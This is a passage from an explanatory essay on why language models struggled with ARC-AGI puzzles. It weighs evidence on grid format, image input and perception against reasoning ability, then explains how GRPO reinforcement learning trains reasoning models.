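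Xu and colleagues then made two versions of some simple tasks, one with horizontal objects and one with the same objects turned 90 degrees. In the text, a horizontal object is an unbroken run, while a vertical one is split across several rows. They also tried replacing the grid with a list of its objects and their attributes, which a separate program called ARGA produced. The table shows how many of 50 tasks GPT-4 solved.

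| Task type | Grid as text, horizontal | Grid as text, vertical | List of objects, horizontal | List of objects, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

Poor reasoning is unlikely to explain the drop from 46 to 1. Filling a vertical shape takes the same reasoning as filling a horizontal one, and GPT-4 could do both once it had a list of objects.

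Other results from the same experiments suggest that the text format explains at most part of the difficulty. Xu and colleagues created 1D-ARC, a set of puzzles that each consist of a single row of cells, so writing them as text doesn't separate neighboring cells. GPT-4 solved 33 of 50 puzzles in which a block moved by one cell, but only 12 of 50 in which it moved by three. Given a list of objects, it solved 49 of the 50 three-cell puzzles. GPT-4 apparently had trouble with the lengths and positions of runs of identical tokens even in one dimension, so turning columns into rows would not have been enough to help it.

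On the 50 ARC tasks, the list of objects raised GPT-4's score from 13 to 23, and its explanation was correct for 20 of the 23. But ARGA can divide a grid into objects in several ways, and Xu and colleagues used whichever one had worked best for ARGA on that task. This gave GPT-4 a hint about which objects mattered, which may account for part of the gain. On all 400 public training tasks, the improvement was proportionally much smaller, from 81 to 97. GPT-4 failed about three quarters of the tasks in either form.

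### Grid size and the enlargement test

Mikel Bober-Irizar made the best-known case that models struggled with the format. In December 2024, days after OpenAI announced o3, he published *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* under the name anokas. He sorted the ARC-AGI-1 tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids and measured how often each model solved tasks of each size.

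Even the older models did very well on the smallest tasks. Each new model handled somewhat larger ones, but every model before o3 struggled above 512 cells, particularly those before o1. o3 raised the limit to perhaps 4,096. Most of the tasks cluster around 1,024 cells, about as many as in three pairs of 13 by 13 grids. A model will therefore score badly unless it can handle tasks of this size, which make up most of the benchmark.

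Larger tasks might need more reasoning, so Bober-Irizar checked whether people also found them harder, using results from H-ARC, in which about ten people attempted each task. People found some tasks much harder than others, but size made no visible difference. LeGris and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with 1,729 participants. The correlation between output size and people's success was −0.16 on the training tasks and −0.02 on the evaluation tasks, where 0 would mean no relationship. o3 did better than the average participant on small tasks and worse on the largest.

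The direction a model reads the grid in also matters. In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), an earlier paper that Bober-Irizar co-wrote, models received three versions of each task: the original, one with rows and columns swapped, and one rotated by 90 degrees. A task that requires comparing cells in a column becomes easier when the columns are written as rows. GPT-4 solved 59 of 400 easier tasks and 15 of 400 harder ones in their original form, and 85 and 32 when solving any of the three versions counted. The smaller LLaMA-65B improved from 18 to 37 on the easier tasks and from 5 to 13 on the harder ones.

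This comparison gives the models three attempts instead of one, which would help in any format, but the extra attempts probably account for only a small part of the gain. In the H-ARC data, a second attempt in the same format raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by only 7% of its original value, while GPT-4's total rose by 58% in this comparison, although the models and tasks differ. Bober-Irizar expected the effect to shrink in models that reason before answering. Developers of smaller solvers still rely on it, and *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* (2026) describes one that typically works from 40 to 80 rotated, reflected or recoloured views of each task.

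In his most direct test, Bober-Irizar enlarged the puzzles by turning each cell into a 2 by 2 block, which gave each grid four times as many cells. The rules stayed essentially the same. He started with 57 tasks that o1-mini, a small reasoning model, had solved in ARC Prize's testing, and kept the 39 that it solved again on the first try. It solved only 8 of those 39 when they were enlarged.

Bober-Irizar concluded that o1-mini could clearly infer these rules from a few examples, so the larger grids must have stopped it from understanding the task or from writing out the answer. Errors in writing out the answer could explain the whole drop. If a grid has four times as many cells and the accuracy per cell stays the same, the chance of a perfect grid becomes the fourth power of what it was. o1-mini had repeated its success on 39 of the 57 tasks, or 68%, and 0.68 to the fourth power is about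 0.21, which predicts that it would solve about 8 of those 39 with larger grids. The close match is partly luck, because the 39 tasks were the ones o1-mini solved most reliably, and not all of its failures at normal size can have been writing errors. Even so, the drop could have happened without any loss of understanding.

With 39 tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 36%, and even 36% would be a large drop. The more serious limitation is that he tested only one model, because he had no access to o3 and o1 was too expensive. He also didn't give the enlarged puzzles to people, though thicker lines probably wouldn't trouble them much.

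### Writing the rule and carrying it out

*How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning* (Wen, Wang and Bilal, 2025) compared nine ways of showing a model the same grid, using four text formats and five images at different resolutions. The study used five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and mainly one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers first asked the model to describe a grid and scored how accurately it located the important features. A perfect description scored 100, and the score could fall below zero if the model invented enough features. The model's errors ran in the same direction as the text. Given a grid written row by row without separators, it placed a green dot one column too far to the right. Given one written column by column, it placed two dots one row too high. JSON, which uses nested brackets, had the highest average score at 86, compared with 78 for the column format.

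In the second experiment, Wen and colleagues split the task into two prompts and tested a single puzzle, in which spirals grow out of coloured dots. The first prompt asked the model to study the examples and write down the rule with instructions, and the second asked it to apply those instructions to a grid. In some runs the second prompt left out the examples, so the model had to rely on its written instructions alone. The table gives the results alongside the description scores for the same puzzle.

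| Format | Description score | Median share of output cells correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rows without separators | 61 | 0.52 |
| Columns without separators | 70 | 0.47 |
| JSON | 100 | 0.54 |
| Image, 16 pixels per cell | 46 | 0.42 |
| All four together | not measured | 0.69 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that errors in reading a grid carry over into the answer, and that text and images together let a model check one against the other. The image-only result and the gain from combining formats fit this conclusion, but the results for the text formats fit it poorly. With JSON, the model described the grid perfectly, but its answers were hardly better than with plain rows, where its description score was only 61. Accurate reading may have been necessary for this puzzle, but it was not enough. However, the description score covers only one of the puzzle's grids, and the test grids had more dots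 and were harder to read.

The published medians also combine the two stages, writing the rule and applying it. Each run used one format throughout, so the improvement from 0.54 to 0.69 could come from better rules, better application or both.

### Whether unfamiliarity is the real obstacle

In his 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet accepted that a photograph becomes very hard to parse when it is flattened into a sequence of pixels. But he argued that models can read ARC's much smaller grids, because models fine-tuned (trained further) on some ARC tasks can solve small variations of those tasks. He concluded that models fail on new tasks because these require them to come up with a new program.

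Chollet's evidence doesn't separate the two explanations, because fine-tuning gives a model practice at reading the grids as well as practice with the rule. Suppose a task always requires copying the cell above. After enough examples, the model can learn which earlier token to look at, but it might not find the relevant cells in a task with a different layout. A better control would train a model only on reading exercises, such as naming the cell below a given one or copying a column, and then test it on new ARC tasks. If its score stayed low, Chollet's explanation would look much stronger.

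Flattening a grid into a sequence can greatly reduce accuracy, even on familiar tasks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, trained small networks on 400 ARC tasks, with a million examples of each, so the rules were almost certainly familiar. Networks that received the cells as a flat sequence solved 18% of the test cases. The figure rose to 66% when the researchers marked the ends of rows and the borders of the grid and gave every cell a horizontal and a vertical position, and to 75% when they also added information about objects. These networks had only three layers and no pretraining, and the flat version lacked the row markers that language models normally get in a prompt. The result shows that practice on a task doesn't guarantee that a network will parse the grid well, but a large fine-tuned model may well parse it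 better.

Language models of the time also made mistakes on grids with almost nothing to figure out. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked models where an X would end up if it slid in a given direction until it hit a wall or the edge. The answer is a pair of coordinates, so the task requires counting as well as reading. On grids from 5 by 5 to 25 by 25, all within ARC's limits, GPT-4o was right 28% of the time and GPT-4.1 64%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored 92% without extended reasoning. In a word search, models did best with words written from left to right and worst with words that ran up a column. Chollet was too confident about the models available in 2024, but a year later models were already making fewer mistakes on grids of these sizes.

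The strongest evidence against his explanation comes from two experiments that changed the format of tasks but not their novelty. Rotating a task by 90 degrees or doubling its rows and columns doesn't require a new program, yet GPT-4 and o1-mini failed most of the time after these changes. Defending his explanation by calling vertical or enlarged objects unfamiliar to a model trained on text would extend "unfamiliar" to the layout of the input, which is what his opponents meant by a presentation problem.

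Chollet was right about the many failures that the text format doesn't explain. GPT-4 failed 303 of the 400 training tasks even when it was given a list of objects, and it did badly on several kinds of one-dimensional puzzle. The text format made its score understate its reasoning ability, but GPT-4 was still far from a good ARC solver with a better format.

### A handicap that cuts both ways

The effect of grid size led Bober-Irizar to conclude that ARC probably understated how well earlier models could reason, because many of the grids were too large for them. Bober-Irizar also concluded that ARC may have overstated the improvement in o3, the first model able to work with grids of the size that ARC happens to use.

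The more of the early failure scaling proponents attribute to serialization, the less of o3's gain they can attribute to better abstraction. Reasoning training could have raised the score by making models read and write long sequences more carefully. Sinha and colleagues found this kind of improvement in their running-total task, which didn't require models to discover a rule. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't carry out even four steps in one turn, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, carried out more than 100. Scaling proponents can still count this as real and possibly valuable progress, but ARC was designed to measure a different ability.

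Comparing models only on small grids would reduce the problem. Older models already solved many of the smallest tasks, and human results suggest that small tasks are not generally easier to reason about. A large lead for o3 on difficult tasks with small grids would be much better evidence of improved abstraction than its overall score.

Bober-Irizar also asked whether the benchmark or the model is at fault. He repeated an analogy he had heard at a conference, that giving a language model a two-dimensional puzzle is like expecting people to reason in four dimensions. There is a good argument that the benchmark is at fault. ARC is supposed to assume core knowledge and measure what a solver does with it, and core knowledge includes the ability to see connected cells as an object. A person sees those objects almost effortlessly in the coloured grid, but a model that receives digits has to reconstruct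 them first, which makes its test different from the person's.

On the other hand, as Bober-Irizar said, it isn't unreasonable to expect a general intelligence to cope. It could notice that the text describes a grid and convert it into a more convenient form, as a programmer would. Models did not reliably do this even in late 2026. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, in which each frame is a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells. With the frames written as numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions without reaching the goal. With the same frames as images, it reached the goal in 12 to 24 actions, compared with about 10 for a person. Banwait ran each condition only once, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but a gap of this size is unlikely to be chance. This is a defect in the model if the test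 is meant to show whether it can be trusted with an unfamiliar problem in any format, but if the test is meant to show whether it can find an abstract rule, the format is a confound that should be removed.

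## Separating errors of seeing from errors of reasoning

If models did poorly because the grids were written as text, showing them pictures should have helped. In the 2024 interview, Patel suggested that "natively multimodal" models, which learn from images and text together, would arrive within a year and do much better on ARC. Chollet called this an empirical question and expected an answer within a few months.

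The earliest evidence was discouraging. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found that GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did substantially worse than the text-only version on ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that each focus on one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Patel had contrasted native vision with vision as an add-on, so GPT-4V may not be a fair test of the prediction.

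Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in the study of o3's rules mentioned earlier, since retitled *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They gave three reasoning models the same 480 ConceptARC puzzles as text and as images. The table shows how often each model produced the right grid on its first attempt.

| Model | Text | Images | Images, with Python tools |
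|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People scored 73% working from images. The prediction was wrong about these models, which did far better with text, the format that should have handicapped them. o3 solved most of the same puzzles as text, so its score of 5.6% from images can't mean that it was unable to find such rules. The models often failed to work out even the size of the grid from an image, and when they had Python, they often used computer vision libraries to compensate.

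### Describing each image before solving the puzzle

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to measure how much of the failure comes from seeing. In the first stage of their experiment, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) describes each image in words. It sees one image at a time, so its description can't reveal what the images have in common. The researchers prompt it to look for things that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. In the second stage, a model gets the whole puzzle with each description next to its image, infers the rule and applies it. They compared this two-stage method with the usual one, in which a model goes straight from the images to an answer.

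They used three sets of puzzles:

- Mini-ARC is a simplified version of ARC with grids of 5 by 5 cells.
- Bongard-LOGO shows drawings that share some feature and drawings that lack it, then asks which group a new drawing belongs to.
- ACRE shows six scenes with various objects and a board that may light up, then asks whether other combinations of objects would light it. The answer can be yes, no or impossible to tell.

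| Puzzles | Model | Images only | With its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

The gains are similar in percentage points but mean different things on each benchmark. On Mini-ARC, GPT-4o went from solving about 12 of roughly 150 puzzles to solving about 30. Bongard-LOGO has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4o's lead over guessing nearly doubled. ACRE has three possible answers. If Wang and colleagues scored its questions one at a time, LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, did no better than random guessing when it used its own descriptions.

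LLaVA-1.5's score on the ACRE puzzles rose to 82.5% when it was given GPT-4o's descriptions of the scenes. GPT-4o scored 93% when it solved the puzzles alone from the images. Most of the gap between the weaker model and the stronger one therefore disappeared when the weaker model no longer had to interpret the images itself.

This is the most striking result in the paper, but it provides little evidence about whether models can find unfamiliar rules. In ACRE, the rule always concerns which objects light the board. If a red cube leaves it dark and a red cube with a blue ball lights it, the ball must be responsible. Once someone has listed the objects, the solver only has to work by elimination. In ARC, by contrast, the solver doesn't know in advance what kind of rule to look for.

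### Where each failure began

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles and sorted the failures into four types: misreading an example, inferring the wrong rule from correctly read examples, misreading the test image, and misapplying the right rule. If a model made several mistakes, they counted only the earliest. Each cell in this table gives the number of puzzles with images only, followed by the number with descriptions.

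| Outcome | Mini-ARC (50 puzzles) | Bongard-LOGO (100) | ACRE (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread an example | 38 → 22 | 25 → 10 | 29 → 22 |
| Inferred the wrong rule | 4 → 9 | 5 → 12 | 6 → 7 |
| Misread the test image | 1 → 2 | 7 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Misapplied the rule | 1 → 4 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Correct | 6 → 13 | 62 → 73 | 12 → 18 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that about 80% of failures were perceptual. Among the models that had only images, 103 of 120 failures (86%) were perceptual.

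However, counting only the earliest mistake favours this conclusion. A model that misread an example might have missed the rule anyway, and the table would still record a perceptual failure. The descriptions show how often this happened. Across the three sets, they reduced perceptual failures by 41, while correct answers rose by 24 and reasoning failures by 17. On Bongard-LOGO, wrong rules went from 5 of 38 failures to 12 of 27. Seeing went wrong first in 80% of failures, but on these counts, better seeing would have turned only about six in ten of those, or roughly half of all failures, into correct answers.

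The descriptions were also far from perfect. GPT-4o still failed four out of five Mini-ARC puzzles when given them, and 24 of the 37 failures in the sample were perceptual. The experiment therefore can't show how well GPT-4o would have reasoned about grids it saw correctly.

These numbers are also harder to apply to ARC itself than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues write that most frontier models take such benchmarks in their vision-language form. But according to Beger and colleagues, nearly all ARC evaluations, including ARC Prize's, give models the grids as text. A model that gets text can't misread an image, so the low scores on ARC-AGI-1 need a different explanation, such as trouble with columns and large grids, a related problem that these numbers don't measure.

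### What a description adds besides better seeing

Wang and colleagues argue that any gain from a model's own descriptions must come from better perception, because the descriptions don't make the rule easier to infer. But writing a description also gives a model more steps to work through the problem, and it turns the image into text, which language models handle best. Either could raise the score of a model that had already seen everything correctly.

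There is evidence for both effects. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared how models answer the same questions as text and as images of text. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters in response to text and 32 in response to images. Its errors on images came largely from skipping the reasoning steps, and training models to write out their reasoning closed much of the gap between text and images.

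In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) made a similar comparison with 500 mathematics problems and added a control in which the model transcribed each image and then solved the problem from its transcription. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5% from text, 70.9% from images and 76.4% from its transcriptions. It could evidently read the images, but it reasoned worse from them than from its own transcriptions. Lau and colleagues call this a "reasoning-access gap". They ruled out answer length as the cause, which is hard to reconcile with *Reading, Not Thinking*.

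They also report that the model had transcribed the problem correctly in 92% of the cases it got wrong from an image. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model would have missed most of those problems as text too. But newer models still score lower from images than from text. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0% from text and 77.8% from images, and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 76.1% and 66.0%. *MM-OPD* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model mentions the relevant detail of an image in its reasoning and then relies on a distracting one.

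So some of the 11 to 13 points in the two-stage experiment probably came from something other than better perception. We can't subtract one effect from the other, because a page of mathematics and a grid of coloured cells are very different images. The fall in misread examples is direct evidence that the descriptions improved perception, but the claim that they improved nothing else is too strong.

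### The same question for the models of 2026

GPT-4o (2024) and LLaVA-1.5 (2023) had no reasoning training, and both were long out of date when the ACL conference published the paper by Wang and colleagues in July 2026. In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) studied a similar question with newer models. They collected 209 picture puzzles that can be described fully without revealing the rule, and human annotators checked a reference description of each. Models had to describe each puzzle and solve it in the same response. GPT-5.2 then judged whether the description was correct, and it agreed with human annotators 93% of the time.

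The strongest models in that test, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave wrong answers to about 9% to 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly. Reasoning errors had become uncommon on these puzzles but still occurred. Giving models the checked descriptions raised their scores but did not eliminate the errors. However, a reasoning model can work on a puzzle before it writes anything visible, so it may not have used its description to solve the puzzle.

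Seeing is still a serious weakness. On the abstract puzzles in the full benchmark, three frontier models of 2026 averaged between 41% and 71%. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 of 100 mazes from images and 90 from text grids, while GPT-5.4 solved 91 from images. The paper attributes Claude's shortfall almost entirely to errors in converting the image to a grid. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on tasks that require repeated looking, such as counting the connected regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 got 9 of 85 right and Claude Fable 5 got 3, while three people averaged 96%.

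These three tests make it unlikely that ARC scores rose because models learned to see as people do. The scores rose on grids written as text, while models with excellent reasoning still did badly on pictures that people find easy. However, none of the three tests measures performance on ARC, and solving a maze doesn't require inferring a rule.

### Right answers from unintended rules

All these studies score the final answer. Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state its rule, then classified the rules by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect. An unintended rule fits every example but doesn't use the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind.

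In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 produced this rule, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. Gemini's rule also fits the examples but gave a wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule gave the right answer by sorting the values that appear least often and returning the second smallest.

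With Python available and the grids as text, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers. A model's stated rule might also differ from what it did, but the rules matched the answers in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. However, when the researchers repeated 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule got the same classification every time in only about 55% of cases.

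Images produced the opposite pattern:

| Model, with images and Python tools | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. Scaling proponents can cite this as evidence that accuracy hides some ability to abstract, and critics can cite the 27% as evidence that accuracy on text exaggerates it. Each side is right about the format it is describing. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) makes a stronger case for images. On ARC puzzles, models scored about 3 points higher when they wrote their rules from images rather than text, provided that they then applied the rules in text. Text was better for filling in cells exactly.

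The unintended rules also show that text can add new patterns to a puzzle as well as hide ones that people see. Gemini could break ties by colour number only because the text replaced colours with numbers. Someone looking at the puzzle sees red and blue, which have no order. A model that uses an added pattern has reasoned correctly about the input it received. People might have used these patterns too, but Beger and colleagues did not give people the text version.

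Newer models show a similar gap between finding a rule and using it reliably. *PotARCin* tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Besides giving the usual answer, each model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples followed it, make up an example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The models passed all five tests on 21% to 58% of tasks, 25 to 52 percentage points below their scores on the usual answer. But each test took place in a fresh conversation, so the models had to find the rule again every time. Some of the inconsistency is also variation between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 tasks were in both sets.

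For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues generated 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, with ten test grids for each rule instead of the usual few. The best model they tested, Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the rules but all ten for only 23%. A shallow grasp of the rules probably explains some of this gap, but random errors can also produce one. A model that knew every rule but got one grid in ten wrong at random would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Qwen read the grids as text and had to reproduce them exactly, so errors in reading and copying also lowered its score. It did worst on counting (33%) and on telling same from different (36%), and best on finding the centre (83%).

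### A solver that treats grids as pictures

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, a paper by Hu, Cy and colleagues at the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, drops language altogether. Its network, VARC, turns one image into another. It places the input grid on a 64-by-64-pixel canvas, cuts the canvas into 2-by-2 patches, and processes the patches with a vision transformer, a standard network for images. It then predicts the colour of every output pixel. A learned code, the task token, identifies the task.

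VARC has 18 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. It learned from the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and about 1,000 extra examples of each, and it briefly retrained on each new task's examples before answering. On the public evaluation tasks, it scored 54.5% with two attempts. A combination of several networks scored 60.4%, about the same as the average person in LeGris and colleagues' study. On ARC-AGI-2, VARC scored 8.3% and the combination scored 11.1%.

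The most informative part of the paper for this dispute is a series of changes to the network, each made on top of the last:

| Version | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Basic network | 26.8% |
| Position of each cell in two dimensions | 32.8% |
| A better encoding of two-dimensional position | 43.0% |
| Patches that can contain several cells | 45.4% |
| Training with grids moved around the canvas | 48.3% |
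| Training with grids enlarged | 54.5% |

These changes build in the facts that cells have neighbours in two directions and that a shape stays the same when it moves or grows. They give the network no information about any particular rule, yet the score doubled. Li and colleagues had already shown with vision transformers that such information helps with familiar tasks, but their networks could not solve new ones. Hu and colleagues extended the result to new tasks, which is good evidence that a large part of ARC's difficulty lies in representing the grid.

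General models may not fail for the same reason. VARC trained only on ARC tasks and can do nothing else. It also retrained on each test task, so it could learn in a way that a language model with fixed weights can't. It doesn't output a rule, so nobody can check whether it found the intended one. Mondorf and colleagues trained the same network on the three examples of each of their new puzzles, without the extra retraining or multiple attempts, and it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24 examples of each puzzle, it got 77.4%, more than any language model in their study. A network with good vision can therefore learn these rules, but in this setting it needed many more examples than a person does. *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* (2026) added language to VARC, and the gains were concentrated in tasks that require inferring an abstract rule, which also suggests that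 vision alone is not enough.

### Whether seeing is part of abstraction

Separating errors of seeing from errors of reasoning assumes that seeing and reasoning don't overlap. In the joining puzzle from earlier, a solver could describe the new input as sixteen digits or as "a blue cell above a grey one in the same column". The second description practically contains the answer. A solver that produces it has already decided which cells matter and which relation between them to mention, and that is much of what we mean by abstraction. If describing the input involves these decisions, then calling mistakes in the description "perceptual" doesn't excuse the model.

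Bongard problems, the older puzzles that inspired Bongard-LOGO, show this especially clearly. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) argues that the essence of these puzzles is defining new visual features for each problem. In one, the solver has to notice that shapes have a "neck", a feature nobody would list without first seeing the other drawings. The puzzles in *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) also depend on recognising real things in coloured cells. One requires the solver to find the cat in a grid and recolour its eyes, ears and tail. Chen and colleagues expected models to do better on such shapes when given a picture as well as the numbers, and their results supported this.

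Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also could not always separate seeing from reasoning. They left puzzles about rotated figures and three-dimensional shapes out of their description test because they couldn't put them into words without losing information or risking giving away the transformation. Their estimate of reasoning errors therefore covers only puzzles in which seeing and reasoning are easy to separate.

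Wang and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. Their describer saw each image alone, so it could supply only general-purpose observations, such as a red square in a corner. These observations correspond to the core knowledge that ARC assumes, so scaling proponents can fairly discount failures to make them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) similarly notes that a five-year-old's visual processing benefits from 500 million years of evolution. But ARC was designed to test whether a solver can look again and find a feature that matters only in one particular puzzle. The wrong rules that became more common on Bongard-LOGO after GPT-4o was given descriptions may be failures to find such features.

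There may be no sharp line between seeing and reasoning inside the models either. Mondorf and colleagues examined how Qwen3.5-27B represents puzzles across its layers. In the early layers, puzzles with similar layouts had similar representations. By the middle layers, the model grouped puzzles more by what the solver has to do, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the grids looked different. The shift was gradual, and the study doesn't establish that the model uses these groupings to find its answers.

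In an interactive game, the conclusion can depend on what counts as seeing and what counts as reasoning. Banwait wrote software that analyses ARC-AGI-3 frames and tested it on 23 games not used in its design. It recovered the grid layout perfectly, but its guesses from a single frame about what the objects were for were right only 6% to 50% of the time. In another trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up all its actions on a difficult level when it had only screenshots, then solved the level in six actions after a briefing on what each object did. Banwait attributes the failure with screenshots entirely to perception. But the briefing also explained the game's mechanics, which an ARC-AGI-3 player is supposed to discover.

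## How reinforcement learning trains a model to work out new problems

A model that reads a puzzle perfectly still has to find the rule, and it can use a chain of thought to try ideas and reject them. Reasoning training rewards correct final answers, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of chain that lead to them.

### Scoring a group of attempts

The best-documented method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how it works. For each training problem, the current model writes a group of chains of thought, each ending in an answer. A program compares each answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives the attempt a reward r of 1 or 0. It doesn't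 judge the reasoning. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, which I leave out of the arithmetic here.) The advantage of an attempt is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The training step changes the weights to make the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and the tokens in the six failed attempts less likely, roughly in proportion to these advantages.

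| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success therefore has much more influence than a routine one. Two other parts of the formula restrain the training. One limits how much a single update can gain from making a chain more likely, and the other penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over a long run.

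The method is crude because every token in a chain gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake, recovers and reaches the right answer, training encourages the mistake along with the recovery. The difference between useful and useless steps shows up only over many attempts. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever discussed an alternative with Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. This was a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt whether it is going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows it was a bad move without finishing the game. DeepSeek decided against using one, partly because a reasoning model may later revise what it has written, which makes an unfinished chain a poor guide to the result. Sutskever thought deep learning could cope with that, but he expected value functions only to speed up training, not to make possible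 anything that couldn't be done without them.

### Why the model has to succeed sometimes

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out how awkward this is, since the problems beyond a model's reach are the ones that would teach it most. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts, which gives these odds of getting any signal:

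| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model learns from only about one group in 60. The weak version of the scaling view therefore needs pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, because pretraining has to raise the success rate far enough above zero for the model to start receiving rewards.

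A model may still learn to solve a problem that it fails every time at first. Practice on easier problems may raise its success rate on harder ones from zero to one in a hundred, which makes the harder problems useful for training too. Patel's Believer was counting on this kind of progression in 2023. The main dispute about reinforcement learning is how far this progression can go.

### How checking and backtracking can spread

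Nobody has to reward checking directly for a model to learn it. Suppose a model picks a sound approach to some kind of problem 30% of the time. In a few of its chains it also happens to check the result. Say the check catches 80% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one, and that the model starts again once when it finds an error. Those chains succeed with probability

0.30 + (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 0.47.

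Reasoning chains that include a check succeed 47% of the time, compared with 30% for those that don't. Phrases that introduce a check therefore appear more often in rewarded chains, and training makes them more common. Trying a second method or going back to an earlier step becomes more common in the same way. This works only if the base model already does these things sometimes and its checks are better than chance. The Believer thought the second condition was easy to meet because models seemed better at evaluating reasoning than at producing it. It is even easier to meet on ARC, where a solver can test any rule on the example pairs before using it.

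Proponents call these habits general because they don't depend on the subject. Substituting a solution back into an equation is much like testing a proposed rule on the second pair of grids. But checking can only reject bad ideas. A model that rules out "fill the whole row" in the joining puzzle still needs a better candidate, and practice in algebra may not help it find one.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

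OpenAI released reasoning models before DeepSeek did, but DeepSeek published far more about its own. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most useful for this question because Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it human examples of reasoning. Training took 10,400 steps. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

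On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's chains of thought grew steadily longer over the same period, although the reward did not favor length.

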